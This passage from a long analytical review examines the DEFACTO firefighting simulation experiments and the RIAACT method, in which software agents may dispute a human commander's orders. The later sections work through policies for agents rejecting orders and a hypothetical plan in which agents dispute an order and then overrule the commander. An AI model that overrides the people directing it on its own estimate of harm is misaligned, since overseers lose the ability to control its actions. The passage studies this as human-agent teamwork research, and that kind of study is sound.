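To explain the second conclusion, they pointed out that the software-only team improved with every increase in size, so the fall under AH and A_TH must come from human involvement. That is reasonable if "human involvement" means the whole arrangement, including the rules for handing over tasks, but it does not show that the volunteers made bad decisions. Tasks stop circulating among the engines once they reach the volunteer's list, so a volunteer who looked away for a minute could lose a building that the agents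 would eventually have reached.

Running A_TH with nobody at the screen would have helped to separate the volunteer's effect from that of the handover rule. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team of 10 saved 200 buildings under A_T, 180 under A_TH with a volunteer, and 120 under A_TH with nobody at the screen. The handover rule would then account for a loss of 80 buildings, and the volunteer for a gain of 60. If the team instead saved 180 with nobody at the screen, the volunteer would be contributing nothing. Neither 2005 paper includes such a run.

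### How far three people and three runs can go

One counterexample is enough to show that involving a human does not always help, so three volunteers can show this if the differences are larger than the ordinary variation between runs. They are far too few to establish how common the problem is. Two of the three had a drop in performance at 6 engines. Even if the three were a random sample of possible commanders, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share with such a drop would run from about 9% to 99%.

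Schurr and colleagues did not report the spread of the runs or any significance tests, so it is hard to tell whether the differences exceed ordinary variation. The fire chief experiment gives a rough idea of the likely spread. In three of its four combinations with a human, the standard deviation was between 23% and 37% of the average score. If the DEFACTO runs varied by similar proportions, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 19% to 30% of the average score. A fall of 20% between 4 and 6 engines could then easily be due to chance, while a fall by half would be much harder to explain that way. The researchers called the drop "noticeable" in one passage and "sharp" in another, but did not state its size in the text.

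Suppose that going from 4 to 6 engines made no difference, and that each average was equally likely to rise or fall. AH and A_TH would then both fall for a given volunteer a quarter of the time. The reported pattern, in which both fall for at least two of the three volunteers, would occur by chance about 16% of the time. If extra engines normally help, as they did for the software, chance would produce the pattern less often. But the researchers picked it out after seeing the data. With three volunteers, three strategies and two increases in team size, they might have noticed some other striking pattern instead.

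The result at 10 engines has a similar weakness. If all four strategies were equally good there, A_T would come first for at least two of the three volunteers about 16% of the time. If the same software-only average was used for all three volunteers, the figure rises to about 23%, because one lucky average would beat all of them at once. An unlucky average at 4 engines would likewise make all three volunteers look helpful. More software-only runs would have been an easy way to reduce this risk, since they needed no volunteer.

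These calculations leave out the size of the differences, so they probably understate the evidence in the charts. But they show that the agreement among volunteers is not strong evidence by itself.

Practice may also have affected the results, because each volunteer faced the same starting fires 27 times and could learn where they were and which ones spread fastest. A real commander couldn't do this, so the runs may overstate how much a newcomer would help. Nearly seven hours of similar runs could also tire or bore people, which would have the opposite effect. Neither 2005 paper gives the order of the runs. If a volunteer finished all the runs with 4 engines before starting on 6, practice should have raised the later scores, so a drop in scores with 6 engines would be more convincing. If the volunteer did all the A_TH runs last, practice could explain some of A_TH's advantage over H.

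Using the same fires in every run made the runs easier to compare, since no strategy could benefit from an easier emergency. But it also means the results cover only one emergency. With twice as many fires, the agents would run out of free engines sooner and refer more tasks under A_TH, and the software could overtake the volunteers at a quite different team size.

The teams were also small, and the researchers tested only three sizes. They had no results for 5, 7, 8 or 9 engines, so the dip at 6 could be part of a wider range of poor performance or due to chance. The recovery at 10 does not settle this, because the next result would usually be better even if the dip were due to chance. Above 10 engines, only the model supports the claim that A_T becomes the best strategy for large teams.

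Schurr and colleagues called the experiments "preliminary" in *The DEFACTO System*, although they also called them extensive when comparing them with the 2003 work. "Preliminary" seems more accurate. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that adding a human always helps, but it can't reliably show the team size at which a human stops helping.

### Choosing a strategy for each commander

No strategy was best throughout, so Schurr and colleagues concluded that a team needs several strategies and must be able to choose among them. They base the choice on the short test of each commander under H with about 4 engines. The better a commander does compared with A_T, the larger the team in which they would still involve that person.

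With three runs, the test would take 45 minutes per commander, which is practical for a fire department. But the researchers gave no formula or table for turning the result into a maximum team size. They wrote only that, with such an estimate, "we may begin to select the appropriate strategy."

With 4 engines, involving any of the three volunteers was better than leaving the agents alone, so a simple pass mark would have approved all three. With 10 engines, it was apparently best to keep volunteer 2 and leave out volunteers 1 and 3. The rule could have made that choice only if volunteer 2 had done best under H with 4 engines. The researchers had the data to check this but did not report doing so. Even if volunteer 2 had done best, that would have been weak evidence for the rule, because it would happen a third of the time by chance.

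The test also measures people under H, although its result is used to decide about AH and A_TH, where the commander's job is different. Under H, a commander sees every fire from the start and can plan for the whole city. Under A_TH, the commander gets the tasks the agents leave, often late, while the agents move most of the engines. A person could be good at one job and poor at the other. The researchers reported the drop at 6 engines for AH and A_TH but not for H, so a test under H might have missed the problem in volunteers 2 and 3 even with 6 engines.

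In every run the two papers describe, the researchers set the team's strategy beforehand and the team kept it for the full 15 minutes. Even so, in the introduction to *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr and colleagues wrote that DEFACTO's flexible strategies "alleviate such problematic situations," meaning the cases in which a human or additional engines made the team worse. That is an inference from runs with fixed strategies. A reader can use the charts to pick the best of four strategies for each volunteer and team size, but only after all the runs are over.

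Picking the best result afterwards also makes flexibility look better than it is. Even if all four strategies were equally good, the highest of four three-run averages would be above the true value by about one standard error. With the variation found in the fire chief runs, that would look like a gain of 14% to 22%.

The researchers ultimately want a team that can change strategy during an emergency, which is harder than choosing a strategy once for each commander. Such a team would have to recognize from a few minutes of evidence that a commander had fallen behind, and take back tasks already on the commander's list. The commander would also have to keep track of which decisions the agents were now making. Runs with a fixed strategy cannot measure how much these demands would reduce performance.

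A direct test of the rule would have required new volunteers. Each would first direct 4 engines under H, and the rule would then choose a strategy for that person with 6 and 10 engines. The researchers could compare the number of buildings saved with the numbers saved by always using A_T and by always using A_TH. The comparison with A_T matters because always using it requires no test of the commander, and it was already the best strategy with 10 engines for two of the first three volunteers.

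## What the run records say about why performance fell

Schurr and colleagues left the drop at 6 engines unexplained in *The Future of Disaster Response* and hoped to investigate its causes later. They began to do so in *The DEFACTO System* by examining the run records.

The researchers had predicted that a larger team would raise the number of engines a commander used effectively (AG_H) without affecting decision quality (EQ_H). When performance fell instead, they reasoned that the problem must lie in either AG_H or EQ_H.

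This overlooked a third possibility, that commanders may have started later when they had more engines. The model includes this starting time (t_H). In the worked example, a commander who starts in step 2 under strategy H scores −96 with 4 engines and −30 with 6. If the same commander started in step 3 with 6 engines, the score would be −102, worse than with 4 engines, even though the commander used more engines and decided just as well. Under A_TH the same delay lowers the score less, because the agents work in the meantime. The researchers did not report how quickly the volunteers responded.

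### Effective agents and the number of orders

The researchers measured AG_H by dividing a volunteer's allocations by the software-only team's allocations per engine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the software makes 180 allocations with 6 engines, or 30 per engine. A volunteer who makes 90 allocations with the same team has an AG_H of 3. The calculation assumes the software uses all its engines effectively.

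AG_H was about the same with 6 engines as with 4, so it could not explain the sharp fall in the number of buildings saved. The researchers therefore looked for another cause.

AG_H may have been dismissed too early, because the measure counts orders whether or not they achieve anything. If a volunteer sends an engine to one fire and then redirects it to another, that counts as two allocations, even if the engine reaches neither. A volunteer who kept redirecting the same two engines could have the same measured AG_H as one who sent six engines to six fires and left them there. The number of engines doing useful work could therefore have fallen while measured AG_H stayed level.

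The researchers next checked whether the volunteers had simply given fewer orders. The table lists the total number of allocations each volunteer made.

| Strategy | Volunteer | 4 engines | 6 engines | 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 91 | 92 | 154 |
| H | 2 | 138 | 129 | 180 |
| H | 3 | 117 | 132 | 152 |
| AH | 1 | 118 | 128 | 132 |
| AH | 2 | 146 | 144 | 72 |
| AH | 3 | 133 | 136 | 97 |
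| A_TH | 1 | 104 | 83 | 64 |
| A_TH | 2 | 109 | 120 | 38 |
| A_TH | 3 | 116 | 58 | 57 |

Schurr and colleagues called the order totals for 6 engines comparable to those for 4. That is fair for H and AH, where no volunteer's total changed by more than 13%, but not for A_TH. In A_TH, volunteer 1 gave 20% fewer orders with 6 engines, volunteer 2 gave 10% more, and volunteer 3 gave half as many (58 instead of 116).

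This second check also repeats much of the first, since AG_H is the number of allocations divided by the software's rate per engine. If that rate was the same for both team sizes, volunteer 3's AG_H under A_TH must have halved along with the allocations. The researchers plotted one AG_H curve for each volunteer, not one for each strategy, so such a drop would not be visible. They showed the curves beside a chart of performance under H, and the level values match the H totals well. If the curves describe H, they provide little evidence about AH and A_TH, the two strategies under which performance fell.

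Even so, the lower number of orders does not satisfactorily explain volunteer 3's results. This volunteer gave almost the same number with 10 engines (57), when the team's performance recovered. Under AH, volunteer 3 gave slightly more orders with 6 engines than with 4, but performance still fell. Volunteer 1 gave a fifth fewer orders under A_TH, and the researchers reported no drop in performance.

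Under A_TH, the commander should also give fewer orders as the team grows, because a larger team is more likely to have a free engine and so refers fewer tasks to the commander. Volunteer 3's 58 orders could mean that few tasks arrived, or that many arrived and the volunteer couldn't keep up. The number of tasks waiting on the volunteer's list would distinguish these cases, but the published figures don't include it.

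### Engines sent to each fire

The researchers found no general shortage of orders, so they looked at the quality of the orders. In the simulator, a fire is more likely to go out, and goes out sooner, when more engines fight it, so they used the average number of engines assigned to each fire as a sign of how well the volunteers allocated them. Under AH and A_TH, this average was clearly lower with 6 engines, and the researchers concluded that EQ_H had fallen. They called the difference significant but did not report a statistical test.

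It is odd that volunteers with two more engines would send fewer to each fire. If they gave the same number of orders, those orders must have covered more fires. For instance, 120 orders would cover 40 fires at 3 engines per fire and 48 at 2.5.

The volunteers may have spread their engines too thinly, as the researchers supposed. Or they may have had more fires to cover because the earlier ones had spread. In that case, the low average would be a result of the team's poor performance rather than its cause. The first few minutes of each run could help settle this, because every run began with the same fires. If the volunteers were already sending fewer engines to each fire before any had spread, their allocations would be a more likely cause.

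The measure also assumes that concentrating engines is always right, but splitting the team is better for small fires. Suppose two small fires will each spread after 5 minutes, and the commander has 6 engines close to both. One engine takes 12 minutes to put out a small fire, and extra engines shorten the time in proportion. With 3 engines at each fire, both are out after 4 minutes. If all 6 engines go to the first fire, they put it out in 2 minutes, drive for 2 minutes, and need 2 more minutes for the second fire, which spreads before they finish.

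Now suppose each fire takes one engine 24 minutes. Three engines would need 8 minutes, so a split team would lose control of both fires, while all 6 engines together could put out one in 4 minutes. Under the researchers' measure, the better decision scores higher in this case, but the worse one scores higher in the first case. A more direct measure of quality would compare each allocation with the alternatives available at that moment, for example by rerunning the simulation from the same point with a different order.

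Under AH and A_TH, the agents also assigned engines to fires. If the averages include those assignments, they describe the whole team's decisions, and a fall is not evidence that the volunteer's judgment got worse. Schurr and colleagues also reported the result for the two strategies without separating the volunteers. If the average fell as much for volunteer 1, who had no reported drop in buildings saved, that fall would be a poor explanation for the other two volunteers' drop in buildings saved.

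### Engines sent back and forth

The group also published the number of task changes for volunteer 2. The table lists these counts next to the number of orders the volunteer gave.

| Strategy | Engines | Orders by volunteer 2 | Task changes | Task changes per engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AH | 4 | 146 | 34 | 8.5 |
| AH | 6 | 144 | 75 | 12.5 |
| AH | 10 | 72 | 14 | 1.4 |
| A_TH | 4 | 109 | 54 | 13.5 |
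| A_TH | 6 | 120 | 231 | 38.5 |
| A_TH | 10 | 38 | 47 | 4.7 |

Under both strategies, task changes peaked with 6 engines, the team size at which volunteer 2's performance fell. The peak was especially high under A_TH, where each engine changed task every 23 seconds on average if the count covers a single 15-minute run, or every 70 seconds if it covers all three runs. Either way, many engines probably had too little time to drive to a fire and put it out.

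These counts suggest that the volunteer and the agents were interfering with each other. Suppose Engine 3 is driving north to a burning warehouse when the commander sees a fire beside a school in the south and sends it there. The engine turns around, and its proxy passes the warehouse task to the other engines as a token. They are all busy, so the token comes back to Engine 3's proxy, which accepts it because the engine is still closer to the warehouse, and the engine turns north again. A minute later, the commander notices that no engine has reached the school and repeats the order. By then Engine 3 has driven for several minutes without spraying water on either fire, although it could have put one out by following either plan.

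Comparing the task changes with the volunteer's orders supports this explanation. If each order redirects at most one engine and both counts cover the same runs, volunteer 2's 120 orders under A_TH account for at most 120 of the 231 task changes, so the agents made at least 111. With 4 engines, the volunteer's 109 orders could account for all 54 changes, so the agents may have made none. In the larger team, the agents were therefore changing engines' tasks often, even though the volunteer was still giving plenty of orders.

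Interference might also explain why teams of 6 engines did worse than teams of 4 or 10. Under A_TH, volunteer 2 gave about 27 orders per engine with 4 engines, 20 with 6 and 4 with 10. The volunteer may have been in control most of the time with 4 engines, and the agents may have been with 10. With 6, both may have been directing the same engines. This explanation is speculative because it rests on one person's results for three team sizes.

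The group published task changes for only one volunteer, whose performance fell, and this is the main weakness of the evidence. If volunteer 1 had as many task changes with 6 engines but no drop in performance, the changes would probably not be the cause. Volunteer 3's count would show whether the other person whose performance fell also had many task changes. A count for the software-only team would show how often agents change tasks without human involvement.

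A fire that is already out of control can also cause frequent task changes. As new fires start, the proxies have more tasks to compare and more reasons to move engines. Some of these moves are sensible, such as leaving a building that is beyond saving for one that can still be saved. Counting reversals would therefore be most useful, meaning cases in which the commander sends an engine to one fire, an agent redirects it, and the commander sends it back. Comparing the two strategies would provide another check. Between 4 and 6 engines, task changes more than quadrupled under A_TH but only about doubled under AH, so if task changes caused the drop in buildings saved, the drop should be larger under A_TH.

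### Missing information and overload

In *RIAACT*, Schurr and colleagues later attributed the commander's harmful orders to the complexity of the situation and the lack of an up-to-date local view. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe repeated this explanation in 2009, arguing that the agents had local information that the commander lacked.

For example, the commander's map might show a building as burning when the engine agent outside can detect that the fire is almost out. Sending three more engines would seem sensible from the map, but they wouldn't be needed. The volunteers were especially vulnerable to such mistakes because they didn't have the 3D view.

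This explanation is plausible, but the run records offer little direct support for it. The published measurements do not compare what a volunteer knew with what the agents knew when an order was given. The volunteers also lacked the local view when they had 4 engines, yet all three improved on the software at that size. The gap in knowledge could explain the drop at 6 engines only if it grew with the team, perhaps because a commander with more engines has more local situations to track. By the same reasoning, the volunteers' orders should have been even worse with 10 engines, but the team's performance recovered at that size. The explanation could still fit if the volunteers did less harm because they gave fewer orders, as volunteers 2 and 3 did under AH and volunteer 2 did under A_TH.

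The model's ceiling on AG_H suggests overload as a different explanation. An overloaded commander might see everything needed for a good decision and still decide too late or not at all. Volunteer 3's 58 orders under A_TH would fit this if many more tasks were waiting on the list. However, under H the three volunteers together gave 353 orders with 6 engines and 486 with 10, so they had not reached their fastest rate of giving orders. They could still have been too busy to give good ones.

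| Explanation | Where the harm should be greatest | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Interference: the commander and agents undo each other's orders | AH and A_TH, since agents cannot assign engines under H | Give either the commander or the agents control of an engine until its task is finished |
| Information gap: the commander doesn't know what the agents can see | H, since the commander gives every order | Show the commander the local view, or let agents object to orders |
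| Overload: the commander has too many decisions to make | H, since every decision goes to the commander | Send the commander fewer decisions, or add a second commander |

No drop was reported under H, which relies most heavily on the human. If missing information or overload were the main cause, performance under H should have fallen at least as much, so the result favors interference as the explanation. The evidence is indirect and comes from three people, and a small drop under H could have gone unreported.

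More than one explanation may be right. An information gap can lead to interference, since an agent that sees a fire going out will tend to choose a different task from the one the commander assigned. Overload can also lead to interference if the commander forgets an earlier order and gives a conflicting one. Volunteers 2 and 3 may also have had different problems, because volunteer 2 kept giving orders under A_TH with 6 engines while volunteer 3 gave half as many.

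The cause matters because fixing one problem can make another worse. Letting agents object to orders, as the group's later RIAACT method does, may prevent mistakes caused by missing information, but it also gives an overloaded commander more to deal with. Locking an engine to the commander's order stops it from going back and forth, but it also stops the agent from correcting an order based on an outdated map.

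More detailed records could have distinguished between the explanations. They would need to show whether the commander or an agent made each task change and how soon someone reversed it. Frequent reversals would point to interference. Records of how long tasks waited on the commander's list would help detect overload, especially if the waits grew with the list. To measure the information gap, the researchers could save the information the engine's agent had at the time of each order and count how often that information contradicted the order. They would also need to check whether those orders led to worse results, because an agent with only a local view can be wrong about what is best for the city.

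New runs that change one condition at a time would give stronger evidence. With 6 engines under A_TH, the researchers could lock each engine to its current task in one set of runs, give the volunteer the agents' local information in another, and slow the simulation in a third. If locking the engines removed the drop and the other two changes did not, interference would be the best explanation. Slowing the simulation would be the hardest change to interpret because it would also give the volunteer more time to look for missing information and notice when an agent had redirected an engine.

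## Experiments with a simulated commander who can be contradicted

Under the strategies the volunteers tested in 2005, an agent could not tell the commander that an order looked wrong. Schurr and colleagues gave agents that ability in RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time), a method they published in 2008 and extended in 2009. An inconsistency arises when the agents expect a human decision to hurt the team, or when the human disagrees with a decision the agents have made.

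The researchers had concluded from the volunteers' results that a team should neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human input. RIAACT adds the option of disputing a decision while there is still time, and it calculates how much time a dispute needs.

### When an agent should not obey

The group had already looked at disobedience in *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham, Bowring and colleagues, 2006), which applied two laws of robotics from a 1942 science fiction story by Isaac Asimov to teams of people and agents. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let a human come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless that would break the first. Unexpected failures in such teams had prompted the work, and the researchers wanted to guarantee some aspects of the agents' behavior.

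They identified three difficulties. Asimov wrote about one robot and one person, whereas these agents work in teams. The laws also leave "harm" undefined, so a designer has to replace it with something a program can check. For a fire engine's agent, that might be the number of people in burning buildings that no engine is heading for. The paper focuses mostly on the third difficulty, which is that neither agents nor people have perfect information. The researchers argued that an agent must notice when it is too uncertain to apply the laws, and must overcome that uncertainty while still obeying them. They illustrated this in two domains, implementing the laws differently in each.

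Suppose a commander orders an engine to leave a burning house and fight another fire, but the engine's agent thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is inside the house. The first law forbids the engine to leave if someone is inside, and the second law requires it to leave if nobody is. The agent could check the house or question the order, but the other fire may spread in the meantime and endanger other people.

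RIAACT directly accounts for the harm caused by that delay, but it gives up the guarantee. Its agents compare the expected results of disputing an order and carrying it out, and they never refuse one outright. If too little time remains for a dispute, they carry out the order even when they estimate that it will hurt the team.

### Planning against a deadline

RIAACT makes these comparisons with a form of Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after an action, and the rewards. The solution is a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

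In the usual version, time passes in equal steps. If the number of steps is limited, the best action can depend on how many are left, as a course at the University of Washington (2024) teaches. The designer has to choose the length of a step. Suppose the best moment to take a decision back from a slow commander is 3.6 seconds before the deadline. A planner with 5-second steps can take it back either 5 seconds before, which is too early, or at the deadline, which is too late. Shorter steps make the timing more accurate but give the planner more combinations of state and time to evaluate.

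Boyan and Littman (2000), in *Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs*, removed the time steps by making time a continuous part of the state. They studied problems such as planning a route by public transportation, where the value of an action depends on when it starts. For example, walking to the station is a good plan if the train leaves in 15 minutes, but not if it left a minute ago.

A time-dependent process adds two things to the ordinary version. Each action has a probability distribution for how long it takes, and the reward can depend on when the action ends. The value of taking action a in state s, with time t left before the deadline, is:

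Q(s, a, t) = sum over next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × ∫ from 0 to t of d(x) × [R + V(s′, t − x)] dx

P is the probability of reaching s′, and d(x) is the probability density for the action taking time x. R is the reward for the step, and V is the value of the best action available in s′ with the remaining time. The integral stops at t because RIAACT gives no reward for anything that finishes after the deadline. The policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state at each moment.

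Since there are infinitely many moments, a planner has to approximate. Schurr and colleagues used the fastest method they knew of, from *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources* (Marecki, Koenig and Tambe, 2007). This method replaces each duration with a chain of stages whose lengths follow exponential distributions. For instance, three stages averaging 3 seconds each have a total mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of about 5.2 seconds. The chance of an exponential stage ending in the next second is the same however long it has already lasted, so the planner needs to know which stage an action has reached, but not when it started.

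The group argued that earlier planners with fixed time steps could handle only a few steps before the calculation became too large. This is less of a problem for RIAACT's basic model of one decision, which has only seven states. Even with steps of a hundredth of a second, a 20-second period would give a manageable 14,000 combinations of state and time step. Continuous time becomes more useful if designers divide the states more finely or let the team stop an action partway through.

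### The states and actions

RIAACT makes a separate plan for each team decision, such as how to divide the engines among several fires. The decision is always in one of these states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Aa | The agents have control and have not decided |
| Ha | The commander has control and has not decided |
| Adc | The agents have decided and the commander agrees |
| Adi | The agents have decided and the commander disagrees |
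| Hdc | The commander has decided and the agents do not object |
| Hdi | The commander has decided and the agents expect a substantial loss |
| Finish | The team has carried out the decision |

The 2008 version has four actions. *Transfer* passes control between the agents and the commander. *Decide* produces a decision, which the other side may reject. *Resolve* is an attempt to make an inconsistent decision consistent, and *Execute* carries a decision out. The 2009 version adds *Interrupt*, which stops an action before it finishes.

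Suppose the commander sends three engines to a warehouse fire that is almost out, and the agent outside expects the order to waste two of them. The decision is in state Hdi, and the team can either execute the order anyway or try to resolve the disagreement first. If the commander learns that the fire is almost out and redirects the two engines, the decision moves to Hdc and the team carries out the improved order. If the two sides are still arguing at the deadline, the team gets nothing for the decision.

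State Hdc also covers cases where the agents lack the information to object. Agents that know little will therefore rarely dispute an order, and the model will give undisputed orders the higher reward for consistent decisions even when they are bad.

Schurr and colleagues treated the policy as a plan shared by the whole team, so that several agents who notice the same problem don't all start arguing with the commander. An agent that detects an inconsistency asks the team to commit jointly to resolving it, and the team learns when the dispute has succeeded or can no longer succeed. This also avoids solving one large planning problem that covers every agent's separate choices, which would take far more computation.

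Joint commitment might also reduce the apparent interference in the 2005 run records. An agent would have to raise a dispute before sending an engine back to its earlier task, so the engine would get one settled order. The RIAACT experiments did not measure this possible benefit.

Schurr and colleagues left open how the two sides settle a dispute, so that designers could use the framework with any method. The content of the dispute matters because a commander can judge a specific claim, such as "the warehouse fire is nearly out", much faster than a bare warning. For example, *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* (Ackerman, 2015) describes a Tufts University project in which a small robot refused to walk off the edge of a table and gave safety as its reason. From that reason, the person could tell what information the robot lacked, and the robot obeyed after the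 person promised to catch it.

### The policy for a team of six engines

The researchers worked out a policy for a team with six engines and one decision to make. They measured rewards in buildings saved, out of ten that could catch fire. The 2009 paper uses these rewards:

| Who decides | The other side agrees | The other side disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6 | 5 |
| Commander | 10 | 7.5 |

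Each side has a 50% chance of agreeing with the other, so before any dispute an agent decision is worth 5.5 buildings on average and a commander's is worth 8.75. The agents take half a second on average to decide, and passing control or carrying out a decision takes the same time on average. The commander takes 3 seconds on average to decide, with a standard deviation of 1 second. In the main example, the time to settle a dispute is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds.

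The 2008 paper gives different rewards for the commander, with 6 for a consistent decision and 7.5 for an inconsistent one. This is probably an error, since the team would then lose 1.5 buildings by resolving a dispute over an order, and the same paper describes consistent decisions as earning higher rewards. The paper's policy, in which the commander should keep an open decision until 3.6 seconds before the deadline, also fits the 2009 rewards better. A rough calculation from the stated durations gives 3.8 seconds with the 2009 rewards and 4.5 with the 2008 ones.

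The papers also differ on the unit of time. The 2008 paper uses seconds, which seems too short for some of the events. Nine seconds is very little time for a commander to hear and settle an objection, and engines could hardly drive anywhere in the few seconds before the deadline. The unit doesn't affect the policy as long as all the durations share it, but it matters for judging whether a real commander could keep up.

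With the times in seconds, the policy for the agents is:

- If the agents have control, they pass the decision to the commander when more than 3.9 seconds remain, and otherwise decide themselves.
- If the commander has control but has not decided by 3.6 seconds before the deadline, control returns to the agents.
- If both sides agree on a decision, the team carries it out immediately.
- If the commander disagrees with an agent decision, the team tries to resolve the dispute when at least 14.8 seconds remain, and otherwise carries the decision out.

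The second rule returns a decision to the agents while they still have time to act, a step the volunteers' strategies lacked.

The 14.8-second limit comes from comparing a certain reward with an uncertain one. Carrying out the disputed agent decision is worth 5 buildings. Resolving the dispute first is worth 6 if it finishes in time and nothing otherwise, so the team needs at least a 5 in 6 chance (83%) of finishing in time. Under Normal(9,5), 83% of disputes end within 13.8 seconds. Adding half a second to carry out the decision gives 14.3, close to the published 14.8.

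By the same reasoning, the limit is lower for disputes over the commander's orders because the team has more to gain. Success raises the reward from 7.5 to 10, so the team needs only a 75% chance of finishing on time, which requires about 12.9 seconds.

### Stopping a dispute

Under the 2008 version, the team cannot abandon a dispute once it starts, even to carry out the original decision just before the deadline. This makes the policy very cautious, because starting a dispute puts the whole reward at risk.

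In 2009 the researchers introduced the interruptible action time-dependent Markov decision problem, in which the team can stop an action at any moment. This makes a dispute much less risky, because the team gets the better decision if the two sides settle quickly and can usually still carry out the disputed one if they don't. The minimum time for starting a dispute fell from 14.8 seconds to 5.2.

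The policy also has the team stop disputing a commander's decision after 5.2 seconds. A fixed limit makes sense only for a particular amount of remaining time, since a team with a minute to spare would have no reason to give up so soon. In the simulated emergency, the deadline was 8.7 seconds away, so stopping after 5.2 seconds would leave 3.5 seconds to carry out the order, which is ample for an action that takes half a second on average.

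The published rewards show how much this option is worth. Suppose 8.7 seconds remain, the agents object to an order, and settling the dispute takes a time drawn from Normal(9,5).

- Carrying out the order immediately earns 7.5 buildings.
- Disputing it with no way to stop has a 44% chance of finishing on time, so it earns 4.4 on average.
- Disputing it for up to 5.2 seconds has a 22% chance of success. The team earns 10 if it succeeds and 7.5 otherwise, for an average of about 8.1.

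Without interruption, arguing is much worse than obeying. With it, arguing is slightly better.

### The simulated runs

Schurr and colleagues then tested the policy in DEFACTO with six agents and a simulated human commander. Each run started after the commander had made a decision that the agents considered harmful (state Hdi). The team had 8.7 seconds before the fires would spread to neighboring buildings and become uncontrollable. The runs therefore tested only the choice between disputing an order and carrying it out, not the rules for passing control back and forth.

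The researchers compared three policies. Under *Always Accept*, the agents carried out the commander's order at once, as in earlier systems; under *Always Reject*, they discarded it at once; and under RIAACT, they chose whether to dispute it. The researchers tried five distributions for the time needed to settle a dispute. Using a simulated human made it practical to average 50 runs for each point on their chart.

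They also set the probability that an objection was useful. Agents see only part of the city, so they can object to an order that is good. In the 2008 runs, half of the objections were useful.

RIAACT saved more buildings than both fixed policies, but its advantage shrank as disputes took longer. Its smallest advantage, with Normal(12,2), was still statistically significant (p = 0.0163).

These results are hard to reconcile with the model. The table shows the reward a team should earn for disputing an order if it cannot stop the dispute. The calculation uses the 2009 rewards and allows half a second to carry out the result.

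| Time to settle a dispute | Chance of finishing within 8.7 seconds | Average reward for disputing | Reward for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(3,1) | nearly 100% | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Normal(6,4) | 71% | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Normal(9,5) | 44% | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Normal(12,6) | 26% | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Normal(12,2) | 3% | 0.3 | 7.5 |

The 2008 version had no way to stop a dispute, so by these figures the agents should have accepted the order immediately in every case except the first. RIAACT would then have tied with Always Accept in the other four cases instead of beating it.

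Being able to stop would not explain the result for Normal(12,2) either. Only about 3% of those disputes finish in time, or one or two in 50 runs, and only half of those are useful. An improvement in about one run in 50 would not normally be statistically significant. The p-value may instead refer to the comparison with Always Reject, since the 2008 paper does not specify which fixed policy the p-value is for. Or the simulator's fires may have followed a different pattern from the rewards and deadline used in the plan.

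The 2009 paper reports that being able to interrupt disputes saved 3.2 more buildings. Under the published rewards, winning a dispute with the commander saves at most 2.5 more buildings than obeying. The team without interruption must therefore have done worse than a team that simply obeyed, presumably because it started disputes that it could not finish. The calculation for Normal(9,5) gives a similar difference of about 3.7 buildings between disputes that can be stopped and disputes that cannot, but disputes that can be stopped save only about half a building more than immediate obedience. Most of the reported gain may thus come from avoiding the harm done by long arguments.

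### When the agents are wrong

The 2009 experiments also varied how often the agents' objections were useful. When only 30% were, RIAACT did worse than Always Accept.

Together with the 2008 result, this gives a rough estimate of the harm done by a useless objection, if the two sets of runs were otherwise alike. Disputing was better than obeying when half of the objections were useful, so a useless objection must have lost fewer buildings than a useful one gained. Disputing was worse when 30% were useful, so a useless objection must have lost more than three-sevenths as many buildings as a useful one gained. If a useful objection gained 2.5 buildings, a useless one lost between about 1.1 and 2.5.

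That loss is larger than wasted time alone should cause if the team stops its disputes early enough. A likely reason is that the agents won some of the useless disputes and replaced a good order with a worse one. For example, a commander who sends an engine past a small fire to protect a row of houses may be right, even though the engine's agent can see only the small fire.

The planner's model seems to leave out this risk. In the 2008 model, resolving a dispute always leads to a state with a higher reward. If the model had included useless objections, the planner's policy would have had the agents obey when disputes did more harm than good. Designers could correct this by lowering the reward for resolving a dispute according to how often the agents are wrong. They would first need to measure that rate, which would probably differ between commanders because the agents' objections to a skilled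 commander are more likely to be mistaken. A policy that helps a novice might therefore hinder an expert.

### What the simulated commander leaves out

The RIAACT experiments used no real people and simulated the commander as a set of probabilities for how long decisions and disputes would take and how often the two sides would disagree. The simulation leaves out annoyance, and the tenth objection takes no longer to settle than the first. A real commander may start dismissing objections without reading them, especially if many of the earlier ones were useless.

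The simulation also leaves out the commander's other pending decisions. A real commander who spends 5 seconds discussing the warehouse has 5 seconds less for the other fires. RIAACT plans each decision separately, so it accounts for the delay a dispute causes to that decision but not to the others. This omission matters most for large teams, where the commander already has the most to do. If overload caused the poor results with the volunteers, adding disputes could make those results worse.

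The rewards also rank every human decision above every agent decision, even when the agents think the human is wrong. An order that the agents dispute is worth 7.5 buildings, while an agent decision that the commander supports is worth only 6. Schurr and colleagues had made a similar assumption in their 2005 model, where the commander's decisions were always of higher quality. The 2008 paper does not derive its rewards from the volunteers' runs. With these values, the agents should hand a decision to the commander whenever there is enough time. RIAACT therefore cannot represent a commander whom the team would do better without, as was the case for two of the three volunteers with 10 engines.

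Suppose a disputed order is worth only 3 buildings, with the other values unchanged and 8.7 seconds left. Carrying out the order earns 3. Disputing it for 5.2 seconds and then giving in earns about 4.6 on average. Rejecting it immediately and using an agent decision that the commander dislikes earns about 5. The best plan is to dispute the order for 5.2 seconds and then overrule the commander if the dispute is unresolved, which earns about 6.

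RIAACT cannot choose that plan, because after the commander has decided, the agents can only dispute the order or carry it out. Schurr and colleagues did let designers divide disputed orders into several states with different rewards, so a category for very harmful orders would fit the framework. The agents would also need an action for taking back control after an order, and the designers would have to decide when the agents could use it against the commander's wishes.

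## Fire department training and field trials

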